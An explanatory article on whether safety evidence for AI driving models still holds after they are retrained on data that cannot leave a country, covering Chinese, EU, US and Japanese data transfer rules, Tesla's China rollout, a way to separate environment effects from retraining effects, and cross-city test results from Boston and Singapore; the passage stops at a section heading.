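# Whether safety validations carry over when AI models are retrained on data that cannot leave a country

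## What a regional version is and what a safety validation proves

Driving systems, robots and language models learn most of their behaviour from data. Developers feed examples through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, the weights, until the outputs suit the purpose. The origin of the examples therefore matters, and some countries restrict their export. A company might train a driving model on recordings from the roads of country A, test it there for two years and persuade A's regulator that it is safe enough. It then wants to sell the same cars in country B, whose law forbids the export of road recordings. The company can bring its model into B, but it cannot send recordings of B's roundabouts, road signs and scooter traffic to its main training centre. To train the model on those recordings, it has to use computers inside B. This training produces a second set of weights,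 which has not had two years of testing.

Data localization rules keep data in the country where it was collected, or let it leave only with permission. A regional version is a model that a developer trains or adapts for one jurisdiction, usually on data from there. For example, Tesla has built a training centre in China so that its driving data does not have to leave the country, according to Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*. When Tesla announced an upgrade there in December 2026, reporters could not tell which version of its software Chinese drivers were getting, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026).

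Retraining means any further or fresh training that changes a model's weights. Fine-tuning is a lighter form in which developers continue training an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. A base model is the shared model that several regional versions start from. A system's operating conditions are the situations it has to handle and how often each occurs. For a car, they include road layouts, weather and the habits of other drivers, and the industry writes them down as an operational design domain or target operational domain. For a language model, they would be the languages, subjects and users it has to handle. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

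Domain shift also occurs where no export rule applies, and companies have a routine for handling it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its driving in each new city with a proven baseline and refines its AI where local differences require it (Waymo, 2025). UKTN (2025) reports that the British developer Wayve collected local data in Japan for a month, doubled its performance on an internal measure, and after three months had a global baseline model that drove consistently there. Both companies can use local experience to improve one shared line of models, which data localization makes harder.

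### Four ways into a restricted market

A company can use the same weights in a new region and rely on them to work there, so that only the model's surroundings change. Wayve (2025) describes driving in 90 cities on three continents with a single foundation model (a large general model meant to serve many uses) and no fine-tuning for any region. This result is encouraging, but the training data came from the company's fleets in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo, and from carmakers and other partners. A model this broad depends on pooling recordings across borders, and the pool would lack data from a country with strict export rules.

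Adapting a base model inside B keeps the network's design and starts from the weights that the original training produced. When Wayve expanded to the United States, 500 hours of additional American data, collected over eight weeks, brought its system close to its British performance, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. However, fine-tuning can change any weight, including those behind behaviour unrelated to the new country. The base model's test results therefore describe only the regional version's starting point, and someone still has to show how much its behaviour has changed.

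A company may train a new model from scratch in B with the same recipe, either because it reads the law more strictly or because it wants to keep the two businesses apart. The recipe consists of the network design, the training code, the rules for choosing and labelling data, and the criteria for stopping. The company carries over this recipe but not the weights or the data. This affects quality as well as paperwork, since two teams can follow the same recipe exactly and still produce products of different quality. In the same Wayve results, training on British, American and German data together improved performance in all regions more than training on local data alone.

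The company can instead license a local supplier's model. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) gives the example of a Mercedes-Benz SUV whose assisted-driving system the carmaker developed jointly with the Chinese firm Momenta, and adds that BMW, Volkswagen and Toyota also work with Chinese partners. Much of the car stays the same, and the carmaker must still make the parts work together, but the model's weights and recipe are both new. The driving record from A provides almost no evidence about such a model, but the supplier may have a long record in B, which could well be better evidence for B's roads.

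### The parts of a safety validation

A safety validation consists of the tests, operating records and arguments that a developer offers to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often set it out as a safety case. In the templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Britain's defence laboratory, a safety case contains claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the engineer breaks it into smaller claims until each can be supported by checkable evidence.

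Regulators have moved the same way. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require an audited safety management system, credible simulation, track and road trials, a data recorder and monitoring in service, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The European Union's regulation on automated driving, available on EUR-Lex, calls for manufacturer documentation alongside tests because the systems are so complex.

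For a regional version the mix matters, because the kinds of evidence concern different things.

| Evidence | Weights | Recipe | Organisation | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Yes | No | No | Yes, wherever the test data come from |
| Simulation | Yes | No | No | As far as the simulated traffic copies a real place |
| Operating record | Yes | No | In part, through maintenance and supervision | Yes |
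| Review of the development process | No | Yes | Yes | Through its assumptions about data and hazards |
| Hardware checks | No | No | In part, through manufacturing | Mostly climate and electrical conditions |

A good test score in one setting may not support a safety claim in another. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss YOLOv3, a widely used program for recognising objects in images. Its score on a general collection of photographs can show that the software is of good quality and runs fast enough. But the score is unlikely to support a claim about how well a sensor will recognise things in a particular application, because general photographs are unlikely to represent that environment. A retrained YOLOv3 found at least 87 per cent of the traffic lights in its test images, but this figure supports a safety claim only if those lights resemble the ones on the road. One sample claim in their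 report is specific to the city of Vitoria and pairs the detection rate with the condition that the vehicle drives itself only there.

Simulations are easy to repeat, and engineers can stage a collision without hurting anyone. A company could run every stored scenario from A on the new weights soon after training ends, which would show whether the regional version still handles A's traffic. To test how it handles B's traffic, the company needs simulated road users who behave like B's, but the recordings needed to build them are not allowed to leave B. Simulation would have limits even without that restriction. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, lists the fidelity of simulation among the things that limit practitioners' confidence in their evidence.

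The operating record is the most direct evidence, since it comes from real use. In a separate account of how it decides that a system is ready, Waymo (2025) checks its predictions against data from after deployment. But a record has to be very long to support a strong safety claim. Bloomfield and colleagues use a record of 110 disengagements (moments when the automated system hands over or a human takes over) in 1.4 million miles to derive a sample claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 per cent confidence. Conventional vehicles in the United States have about 2 crashes per million miles.

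Such a record also depends on the circumstances in which it was collected. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, tie operating evidence to a context, meaning both the system and the conditions in which it works. Retraining the system or moving it to another city changes the context, and a regional version usually involves both. They object to the common practice of either reusing an old record in full or discarding it, because full reuse invites overconfidence and discarding the record wastes information that was expensive to get.

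A review of the development process covers the choice of algorithm, the software tools, the data, the training procedure and the competence of the staff. Much of this review still applies in another country if the same company does the work, but the data are different. The company therefore has to argue again that they are sufficient, varied and correctly labelled, possibly to reviewers who are not allowed to view them from abroad. Design documents can also contain unstated assumptions about local conditions. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) asks developers to state what they assume about a system's environment, which would let an assessor in B find the assumptions that do not hold there.

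In the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, a good process can supply a prior belief, a starting level of confidence that trials then confirm or revise. That seems about right for regional versions, since a sound training process is a reason to expect a decent model but a poor substitute for testing the model it produces. After retraining, the same templates call for regression tests, which check that the new version performs as well as the old one.

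Bloomfield and colleagues separate a sensor's resistance to heat, humidity and electrical disturbance from the learned software that interprets its signal, and leave the hardware to conventional bench tests. Those test results remain valid after any amount of retraining, provided that the car keeps the same sensors and computer, which it may not with a licensed system.

### Environment effect and retraining effect

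A regional version differs from the original model in both its weights and where it operates, so comparing their failure rates mixes the effects of the two changes. A little algebra separates them. Let f_A be the model from region A and f_B the regional version in B. Let R_A(f_A) be the failure rate of f_A in region A, meaning the probability that it fails in a scenario drawn at random from A's operating conditions. Those conditions include how often each scenario occurs, as well as which scenarios can occur. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a city that has the same streets in winter and summer, but where the frequency of rain, glare and darkness changes, which can change the failure rate.

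The difference that interests a regulator is R_B(f_B) − R_A(f_A). Subtract the failure rate of the old model in the new region, R_B(f_A), add it back, and group the terms:

R_B(f_B) − R_A(f_A) = [R_B(f_A) − R_A(f_A)] + [R_B(f_B) − R_B(f_A)]

The first bracket is the environment effect, the change in failure rate when the same model moves from A to B. The second is the retraining effect, the change within B when the retrained model replaces the old one. The equation holds for any models because the added term cancels.

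An invented example shows why the separation is worth the trouble. Suppose that 10 per cent of scenarios in A are adverse (heavy rain at night, say) and 20 per cent in B. The old model fails once in 100,000 ordinary scenarios and 10 times in 100,000 adverse ones. The retrained model fails 1.5 times and 4 times. Weighting each rate by how often the scenarios occur gives these failures per 100,000 scenarios:

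| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, f_A | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Retrained model, f_B | 1.75 | 2.0 |

Moving the old model from A to B raised the figure by 0.9, and retraining lowered it by 0.8. A regulator who saw only the old model's 1.9 in A and the new model's 2.0 in B would conclude that little had happened. Retraining also made the model 50% more likely to fail in ordinary scenarios, but the total doesn't show this.

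In the table, the environment effect is 0.9 when measured with the old model and 2.0 − 1.75 = 0.25 when measured with the retrained model. How much harder B is than A therefore depends on the model. The identity uses the old model because that is the one that was validated.

Measuring both bracketed terms requires running the old model in B. A company that ships the same weights does this anyway, and its retraining effect is zero by definition. A company that adapts a base model can test it in B before fine-tuning. Companies that train a new model from scratch or license a supplier's model may never run the old model on B's roads, in which case they can measure only the total.

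All of this assumes that the same test measures every term. In practice the test may change along with the model and the place, which adds a third difference to the sum, the one between the two tests. This can happen when a model is tested on streets it was trained on. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares a driving benchmark's usual division into training and test scenes with a geographic division. In Singapore, at places where a training drive had passed within five metres in nearly the same direction, the model DiffusionDrive scored 6.5 points higher under the usual division than under the geographic one. At the other places the gap was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In Boston the two gaps were 3.7 and −1.6 points, and the second was again indistinguishable from zero. If a company trains its regional version on a few districts of B and then tests both models in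 those districts, the retrained model has the same kind of advantage, and the retraining effect will look better than it would on streets new to both.

The definition of failure can differ too. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes requirements that a test can settle as pass or fail from "soft" ones, such as a United Nations rule that an automated system should aim for steady motion within its lane to avoid confusing other road users. For soft requirements, the manufacturer shows how the system responds in relevant scenarios and the authority judges the evidence. Two authorities could disagree about whether the same car failed by drifting within its lane, and so report different failure rates for the same weights and traffic.

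## How data rules lead to separate regional models

China has spelled out in detail which car data may leave the country and on what terms. On 30 January 2026, eight ministries and agencies issued the Guidelines on the Security of Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data, and they published them on 3 February. The guidelines apply to carmakers, software suppliers, autonomous driving providers, dealers and repair shops, among others, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues Formal Guidelines on Cross-Border Transfers of Automotive Data*. Lawyers disagree about when the guidelines took effect. Zhao, Sima and Xu say they did so immediately, while Mondaq gives the date as 1 July 2026, but they apply now in either case.

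### What China counts as important data

The guidelines allow exports but require permission for "important data", a term in Chinese law for data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked or misused. A company must pass a security assessment by the cyberspace authorities before sending any amount of important data abroad. It needs the same assessment to export ordinary personal information about a million or more people in a calendar year, or sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more. For smaller amounts of personal information, a contract on official terms or a certificate is enough. Most companies need neither if the information covers fewer than 100,000 people and none of it is sensitive.

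Remote access counts as export, so a recording stored on a server in Shanghai falls under the export rules if an engineer in California can open it.

JETRO's *「自動車データ越境セキュリティガイドライン（2026年版）」および「個人情報越境認証弁法」など法規定の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, gives the full list of important data, with 51 kinds of data and the conditions that make each one important. Camera footage and test data count as important if they meet any one of the conditions below, and the list has further conditions for police operations and secret geographic information.

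| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Vehicles that collected the data | 100,000 or more operating in China |
| Raw footage | 2,000 hours or more, or material generated from it |
| Still images | 10 million or more, or material generated from them |
| Sensitive places | Military areas, defence contractors, party and government offices at county level or above |
| Traffic flows | 30 days or more, if they reflect the economy of a prefecture-level city or larger area |
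| Faces outside the car | 32 pixels or more on the shortest side |
| Number plates | 16 pixels or more on the shortest side |

These thresholds are low for a developer of driving systems. Ten cars filming eight hours a day would reach the 2,000-hour limit in 25 days. Wayve adapted its system to American roads with 500 hours of data, which would stay under that limit but would come to 18 million images if stored as still frames at ten a second. A car that drives through town centres will also eventually film a government office. Blurring faces and plates removes only two of the conditions.

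Road footage usually needs a further clearance before a company can apply for the security assessment. If the data include mapping information, such as coordinates, images or point clouds (three-dimensional measurements from laser scanners), the company must first obtain a separate approval or pass a map review. *行稳致远* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun, adds that in principle only organisations with a mapping qualification may handle such data, and that they usually finish the processing inside China. In practice, few companies export mapping data through this process, so a rule that formally allows export with permission can work much like a ban for road footage.

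The industry ministry explains in 中国电子报's *着力提升汽车数据出境便利化水平* (2026) that companies describe the type and volume of the data in their application but do not have to hand over the data itself. The ministry also says it will adjust the criteria as the industry develops, so a company planning several years of training cannot assume today's thresholds will still apply.

### Test data need permission too

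The same list covers much of the material in a safety validation. DLA Piper, an international law firm, describes the product-testing category as data from simulation, track tests and road tests. JETRO's table includes labelled images, simulated roads and traffic, replay files and test scenarios in this category. The official consultation draft, 交通运输部's *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）* (2025), explains that a replay file feeds data back into a system to verify how it performs, and that a test scenario file may contain accidents, hazards or rare situations.

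The draft's definitions of driving datasets also list both training and validation as purposes for footage, vehicle movement data and records of how drivers steer and brake. Huld's translation of the final text, in *China's New Vehicle Data Export Guidelines*, gives the same two purposes for records of drivers' decisions.

The ministries tightened the conditions for test data between the draft and the final version. The draft applied the limits of 2,000 hours and 10 million images only to training data and the features that software extracts from it. In JETRO's table of the final version, the limits also apply to test data and to anything generated from the footage. A simulated junction that a company builds from Chinese recordings may therefore need permission even if it contains no frame of the original video.

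Validation also tends to need more driving than adaptation does. Driving the 1.4 million miles that Bloomfield and colleagues analysed would take about 47,000 hours at 30 miles per hour. A company that kept the footage from that much driving in China would have more than 20 times the amount that triggers an assessment.

Results should be easier to export than recordings, because the list has no entry for failure rates or disengagement counts. However, the draft counts test reports as design documents, and under the final conditions a design document is important data if a major state research programme supported the work or the technology is on an export-control list. A summary of results from a privately funded project can probably leave the country without an assessment. But an assessor abroad who wants to check the summary against the recordings needs permission even to view them on a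 screen.

The guidelines contain nine exemptions, several of them for ordinary business such as selling a car across a border or managing staff. Three relate to safety. They let a company skip the assessment when it sends abroad details of security vulnerabilities, data on security incidents, or the source code of an update that fixes a defect, if it has reported or filed them with the authorities. The ministry says that these exemptions cover important data, and its reading should carry more weight than DLA Piper's, which is that they do not.

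These exemptions help little with validation. The one for security incidents covers cyberattacks and data breaches, not ordinary crashes. The one for updates covers source code, and it is unclear whether that includes the model's weights. Free-trade zones also exempt data that are not on their restricted lists, but Beijing's city government has put the important data from the guidelines on its list, so the exemption does not cover them there.

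### Tesla in China

Tesla dealt with data storage first. In May 2021 it announced that it would keep data from all cars sold in mainland China inside the country, and that October it completed a data centre in Shanghai, according to 林 (2026) in *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？*, a report for Tencent's car news service.

In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that China would not let the company send training video abroad and that the American government would not let it train in China. His claim about China fits the country's rules on important data, which already covered cars before the 2026 guidelines. His claim about the American government is harder to match to a law. US export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it hard to equip a training centre there, but they do not themselves forbid a carmaker to train a driving model there. Musk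 said Tesla was instead learning about Chinese streets from public internet videos and simulation.

In February 2025 Tesla sent its Chinese customers a feature for driving on city streets. 林 describes it as different from the supervised Full Self-Driving (FSD) system that Tesla sold elsewhere. Tesla soon suspended the release while it waited for regulatory approval, AsiaOne reports, and a free trial that began in March also stopped early.

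By February 2026 Tesla had the training centre in China that Gasgoo described, so it could train on Chinese recordings without exporting them. In late May it added China to its list of places where supervised FSD was available. The feature was still inactive 97 days later, according to *Tesla a porté plainte contre une rumeur en Chine* (Bouchaala, 2026), an article on a small French car site.

In August, rumours spread that Tesla had shut its Shanghai data centre. Tesla denied them and reported them to the police (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China*). An insider at Tesla China also called them untrue (TechNode, 2026, *Tesla insider says reports of Shanghai FSD data center shutdown are untrue*). But Lambert noticed that China was missing from Tesla's list of 12 markets for Full Self-Driving. Either Tesla had removed China since May, or the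 two articles refer to different lists.

On 4 December 2026, Tesla began sending an upgrade to cars in China with its newer AI4 computer. The system can now handle intersections and roundabouts under a driver's supervision, but the driver has to take over at motorway toll stations, according to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026). It remains a Level 2 system, which assists a driver who stays responsible. TechNode cautions that the release does not establish that Tesla has the broader approval Musk hoped for in December.

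林 reports that Tesla owners in China saw "FSD V14" on their screens, but the version number doesn't show where Tesla trained the weights. Their cars could be running the American V14 model unchanged, or that model after further training on Chinese recordings, so it is unclear how far the safety evidence from Tesla's American mileage applies to them.

Data rules were only one cause of the delay. Tesla had local storage more than five years before this release and local training about ten months before it. In between, it was also waiting for regulators to approve the product, and the public record does not show how much of the delay came from each cause.

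### Transfer conditions in Europe and the United States

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to export personal data under certain conditions. They may send it to a country whose data protection the European Commission has recognised as adequate, such as Japan. For most other countries, including China, they usually sign standard clauses with the recipient and must check that local law will not undermine those clauses. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok 530 million euros in May 2025, largely because staff in China could remotely access European users' data and the company had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there.

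Road footage contains faces and number plates, so these conditions apply to it. They can also apply to data that look purely technical, and Geopolitechs gives the example of battery measurements linked to a vehicle's identification number. These may count as personal data, in which case they cannot go to a research centre in China without the required procedures. China and the EU have agreed to set up a working group on car data, but their talks so far have covered only non-personal data, which excludes much of what a camera records.

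The American limits depend mainly on who receives the data. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 covers bulk sensitive data going to China and five other countries. Data count as bulk if they include, for example, the precise locations of more than 1,000 American devices, or biometric identifiers, such as facial images, of more than 1,000 people within a year. Companies may not sell or license such data to Chinese buyers, and they may give a Chinese contractor access only under set security requirements. The rule applies even to anonymised data, whereas the GDPR does not cover data that are truly anonymous.

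The American rule could have much the same effect as localization on a Chinese developer testing cars in California, but a British developer such as Wayve faces no such barrier.

Data rules affect language models mostly through their users' conversations. Huld notes that China's thresholds for personal information are the same in other industries as for cars. A chatbot company therefore needs an assessment if, within a year, it sends abroad the conversations of a million identifiable Chinese users, or of 10,000 if the conversations reveal something sensitive, such as an illness. Household robots film people and their homes, so the rules on personal information also apply to the robots' recordings. JETRO's table also includes the source code of the control program for industrial robots that build cars, with the same conditions on state funding and export control as for design documents.

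### "Must be trained in Japan"

Companies sometimes present local training as a legal requirement when the law gives them a choice. A speaker from Huawei, the Chinese technology company that supplies driving systems to several car brands, has said that Japanese data "must be trained in Japan". Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information does not require this. It lets a company give personal data to a recipient abroad if the people concerned consent, if Japan recognises the other country's protection as equivalent, or if the recipient maintains equivalent safeguards. Japan has not recognised China's protection as equivalent, so transfers there need either consent or safeguards. Both are a burden for footage of passers-by, since a company cannot ask each of them for consent.

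A general requirement that training on Japanese data take place only in Japan would also have ruled out Wayve's shared model, which was trained on recordings from Tokyo and abroad.

Chinese law does not force the work to stay in Japan either. One of the nine exemptions in the guidelines covers data that a company collects abroad, processes in China and then sends out of the country, as long as the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data during processing. Huawei could run into difficulty if it mixed Japanese footage with a restricted Chinese dataset, but it could avoid this by keeping the two datasets separate.

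The speaker's "must" is better understood as a commercial or contractual commitment. A Japanese carmaker may well insist that its recordings stay in Japan, and a Chinese supplier may find it easier to win customers by promising this than by explaining its safeguards. Such a promise can bind a company as firmly as a statute, but the parties can renegotiate it, for example to let an outside assessor see some of the recordings.

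### Whether weights can leave when data cannot

A model's weights usually can't be played back as video, so a rule against exporting recordings does not automatically cover them. If the weights are allowed to leave the country, a company can train a model there, then test it in its home country or merge it into its shared model.

The Chinese guidelines treat model weights separately from footage. They include the "parameters" of driving algorithms in the list of important data, and the 2025 draft defined parameters to include weight coefficients. Parameters count as important data if a major state research programme supported the work, if the result won a provincial or ministerial prize, or if exporting them could affect national technological security or the industry's competitiveness. These conditions differ from those for recordings and set no threshold for hours of footage or number of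 cars. A foreign carmaker's weights could therefore be exportable even when none of the recordings used to train them are.

段 and colleagues point out that no list or number defines that last condition, so a company has to argue each case, and a leading driving model is an obvious candidate for meeting it. They also describe an exception for algorithms that come preinstalled in a car and can't be extracted for use elsewhere. Without it, a Chinese carmaker could need an assessment for the cars it exports simply because they contain driving software.

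The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, developers have to show that the chance of extracting someone's data from it is very small. If they cannot, sending the weights abroad may count as a transfer of personal data. The requirement matters more for language models, which can repeat passages of their training text word for word, than for a network that outputs steering commands.

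Governments have also considered controlling the weights themselves. In January 2025 the United States announced export controls on the weights of its most powerful closed models, but it withdrew the plan that May, before companies had to comply. In July 2026 news reports said that China was considering controls on model weights. Chinese developers were still releasing models that December. TechNode listed Alibaba's open release of its Qwen4-35B-A3B model on the 4th, along with a report that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights. Alibaba's release would be hard to reconcile with a general ban on exporting weights, but not with controls on a few selected models.

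Import rules can also block model weights. An American regulation bars automated driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control or jurisdiction, starting with model year 2027 cars. Retraining on data from American roads would not exempt a Chinese developer's software.

If the weights cannot leave B, the company could still gather safety evidence, though less conveniently. It could no longer run the regional version on its test bench in A, but it could bring A's recorded scenarios into B and test the model there. China's exemption for foreign data would let it send those scenarios and their results back out, provided that no restricted Chinese data was mixed in.

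### The route that each rule favours

Each kind of rule makes some of the four ways into a market cheaper than the others.

| Rule | Favoured route |
|---|---|
| Conditions on exporting personal data, as in the EU and Japan | The same weights everywhere, from a shared model that also learns from local data |
| Recordings cannot leave in practice, but foreign weights may enter | Adapting a base model inside the country |
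| Recordings cannot leave, and the company's own weights may not enter | Training from scratch inside the country, or a local supplier's model |
| Only qualified local organisations may collect or process mapping data | A local partner, either to handle the data or to supply the whole model |
| Limits on transfers to named countries, as in the United States | Local adaptation for developers from those countries, a shared model for the rest |
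| A ban on driving software from named countries | A supplier from elsewhere |

China fits both the second and fourth rows of the table. A foreign carmaker can bring in its base model and adapt it in China, as Tesla can at its training centre, but it needs a qualified organisation to handle the mapping data and enough computing power inside the country. A carmaker that lacks either has good reason to buy from a supplier such as Momenta, as Mercedes-Benz did.

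## Driving models in new cities and countries

Before a carmaker adapts its driving model in a country with strict data export rules, it would help to know how much worse the old model would drive there and how much of that loss local training would recover. Measuring this requires testing the old model in both places and the retrained model in the new one. Few published studies report all three tests. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reports them for Boston and Singapore, using public recordings.

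The team, at New York University, worked with end-to-end models, in which a single neural network turns camera images into a path for the next few seconds. The first part of the network, called the backbone, condenses the images into a description of the scene, and a planner turns that description into the path. The team kept the planner the same, changed the backbone, and trained each model on recordings from one city. It then ran the model in another city without further training, an approach called zero-shot transfer.

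### How the tests work

The first dataset, nuScenes, contains drives from Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. It is small, with about two hours of training data per city and about 25 minutes for testing. The test is open-loop, which means the model's plans never move the car. The model receives what the recorded car's cameras saw and plans the next three seconds, and a program compares the plan with what the human driver did. The next plan then starts from where the human driver put the car, whatever the model had planned. The displacement error is the average distance in metres between the planned and actual paths. The collision rate is the percentage of plans that would have hit something in the recording.

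The second dataset, NAVSIM, adds Las Vegas and Pittsburgh. Here a simulation carries out the plan and scores the result, so the model's choices do affect where the car goes. Engineers call this closed-loop testing, although NAVSIM still builds its scenes from recorded drives. The score for a scene is

NC × DAC × [5 × (EP + TTC) + 2 × C] / 12

where NC stands for avoiding collisions that are the car's fault, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, EP for progress along the route, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. The first two terms multiply everything else, so a car that leaves the road scores zero however smoothly it drives.

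The baseline backbone for nuScenes is a Swin Transformer, an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team compared it with three self-supervised backbones, I-JEPA, DINOv2 and MAE, which are trained on images without labels, for example by predicting hidden parts of a picture. Some versions were trained on general photographs and others on nuScenes itself.

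### The identity with measured numbers

With the Swin backbone, the four combinations of training city and test city gave these collision rates:

| | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in Boston | 0.32% | 6.19% |
| Trained in Singapore | 0.62% | 0.58% |

If Boston is region A and Singapore is region B, the identity for the environment and retraining effects becomes:

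0.58 − 0.32 = (6.19 − 0.32) + (0.58 − 6.19)

+0.26 = +5.87 − 5.61

The environment effect is an increase of 5.87 percentage points, and the retraining effect is a decrease of 5.61. A regulator who compared only the Boston model in Boston with the Singapore model in Singapore would see an increase of about a quarter of a point and miss the two effects, each more than twenty times as large. Displacement error follows the same pattern. It was 0.60 metres for the Boston model in Boston, 5.86 metres for the same model in Singapore, and 0.87 metres for the Singapore model in Singapore.

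The Singapore model never trained on driving in Boston. Apart from its backbone's early training on photographs, it resembles a model that a company trains from scratch in B with its old recipe. The Boston test results are not evidence about the Singapore model's weights, but they give some support to the recipe, because the models trained with it had similar collision rates in their home cities.

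How much harder Singapore appears than Boston depends on which model is used to measure it. The Singapore model's collision rate, in the bottom row of the table, barely changes from Boston to Singapore (0.58 − 0.62 = −0.04 points). The same move raised the Boston model's collision rate by 5.87 points.

The net change of 0.26 points is too small to interpret. The Singapore test lasts 24 minutes, or about 2,900 plans at two a second, and 0.58 per cent of them is about 17. The team also trained each model only once, and a second run from a different random start might have changed the rate by as much. The jump to 6.19 per cent is far too large to be explained by the small number of plans or by variation between training runs. It is an increase of 19.34 times in the study's table, which the abstract misprints as 19.43.

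None of these percentages is a crash rate. On a real road, other drivers would brake or swerve to avoid a car following a badly planned path, and a safety driver would take over. Open-loop tests can also overstate performance, because they put the car back on the human's path before small errors can add up and carry it out of its lane. On nuScenes, Naeinian and colleagues measured driving performance as the ability to plan a path that matches a competent human's and hits nothing.

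The Boston model's displacement error in Singapore averaged 3.55 metres for the first second of the plan, roughly the width of a lane. An average error this large suggests that the model's plans had the wrong speed or direction from the start, and not only at junctions. A safety driver would notice such a fault within minutes, so a company is unlikely to release it by accident. The rare errors that matter most in a safety validation would hardly appear in 24 minutes of driving.

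### Good results at home

The team froze one version of I-JEPA that had learned from general photographs, so training on driving could not change it. In Boston it performed almost the same as Swin, with a collision rate of 0.34 per cent against 0.32 and the same displacement error of 0.60 metres. In Singapore its collision rate was 1.76 per cent, compared with 6.19 per cent for Swin. The Boston results alone would have given a company no reason to choose I-JEPA over Swin.

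The displacement error in Singapore would not have distinguished the two models either, as it was 5.87 metres for I-JEPA and 5.86 for Swin. A possible explanation is that a plan that is much too slow misses the human driver's path by metres but hits little. When the team let the same I-JEPA backbone adjust to Boston during training, its collision rate fell to 0.29 per cent there and rose to 5.00 per cent in Singapore.

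With Swin, only the transfer from Boston to Singapore failed. The Singapore model's collision rate rose from 0.58 to just 0.62 per cent when it was moved to Boston. Naeinian and colleagues suggest that driving patterns learned in right-hand traffic conflict with conditions in Singapore. But the Singapore model also had to switch sides of the road, so that change alone cannot explain why only one model failed. The amount of training data cannot explain it either, because Singapore had less.

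Other backbones behaved differently. The displacement error of the adjustable I-JEPA rose by a factor of 6.12 when it was moved from Boston to Singapore and 7.67 in the other direction. A company therefore can't assume that a model that moves easily from one city to another will also move easily in the other direction, or that another company's experience with the same two cities applies to its own model.

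The ratio of the error abroad to the error at home can also mislead. The best result from Boston to Singapore came from an I-JEPA backbone that had learned from nuScenes images in their wide format. Its collision rate fell from 0.65 per cent in Boston to 0.49 per cent in Singapore, a ratio of 0.75, but 0.65 is twice Swin's rate in Boston. The same design trained in Singapore had a collision rate of 3.74 per cent there and 6.53 per cent in Boston. That ratio, 1.75, is fairly mild only because the model already drove badly in Singapore. The study's appendix gives different home figures for the backbones that learned from nuScenes, including 1.31 per cent instead of 0.65 for this I-JEPA backbone in Boston. Swin's figures are the same in the appendix.

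It is also unclear whether this best result was zero-shot. The backbone was trained on nuScenes driving sequences, which come from both cities, and Naeinian and colleagues do not say that they removed the target city's images. If they did not, the backbone had already been trained on images of Singapore's streets, though not on any record of how people drive there. This matters under data localization because unlabelled footage needs the same permission to leave the country as labelled footage.

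NAVSIM allows a partial check, because nuScenes contains no drives from Las Vegas or Pittsburgh. A planner that used only cameras and trained only in Boston scored 74.0 in Las Vegas and 55.8 in Pittsburgh with an MAE backbone that had learned from nuScenes. With the ordinary supervised backbone, ResNet34, it scored 67.9 and 50.0. So learning from driving images can help in cities that are missing from those images. But when the planner also had a laser scanner, the MAE version scored 70.7 and 50.6, below the supervised version's 75.3 and 53.6.

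### When local training did not help

Local retraining looks less promising in the closed-loop results than in the open-loop ones. The table gives the NAVSIM scores, out of 100, for ResNet34 with cameras and a laser scanner.

| Training city (hours of data) | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas (72.7) | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston (12.1) | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
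| Pittsburgh (9.7) | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore (5.8) | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four (100.3) | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

The Boston model scored 31.8 points lower in Singapore than in Boston. A model trained in Singapore scored another 0.5 points lower there, the lowest of all five models. The four single-city models had similar scores in Singapore, and the test there lasts only about an hour, so their order may be chance. But the camera-only planner also showed little benefit from local training, with the Boston model scoring 44.0 in Singapore and the local one 44.6.

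The most likely reason is a shortage of data, since Singapore supplied less than six hours. The model trained on all four cities scored 59.9 in Singapore, almost 19 points more than the local model, even though all of its additional data came from American streets. Wayve also found that pooled data from several countries beat local data alone. If a country keeps its recordings at home and also bars foreign model weights, its cars may drive worse on its own roads. Adapting a base model inside the country would avoid some of that loss, because the model carries over what it learned elsewhere.

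A new place can also be easier than the old one. The Boston model scored slightly higher in Las Vegas than in Boston, and all five models in the table scored highest in Las Vegas.

### A smaller gap with another planner

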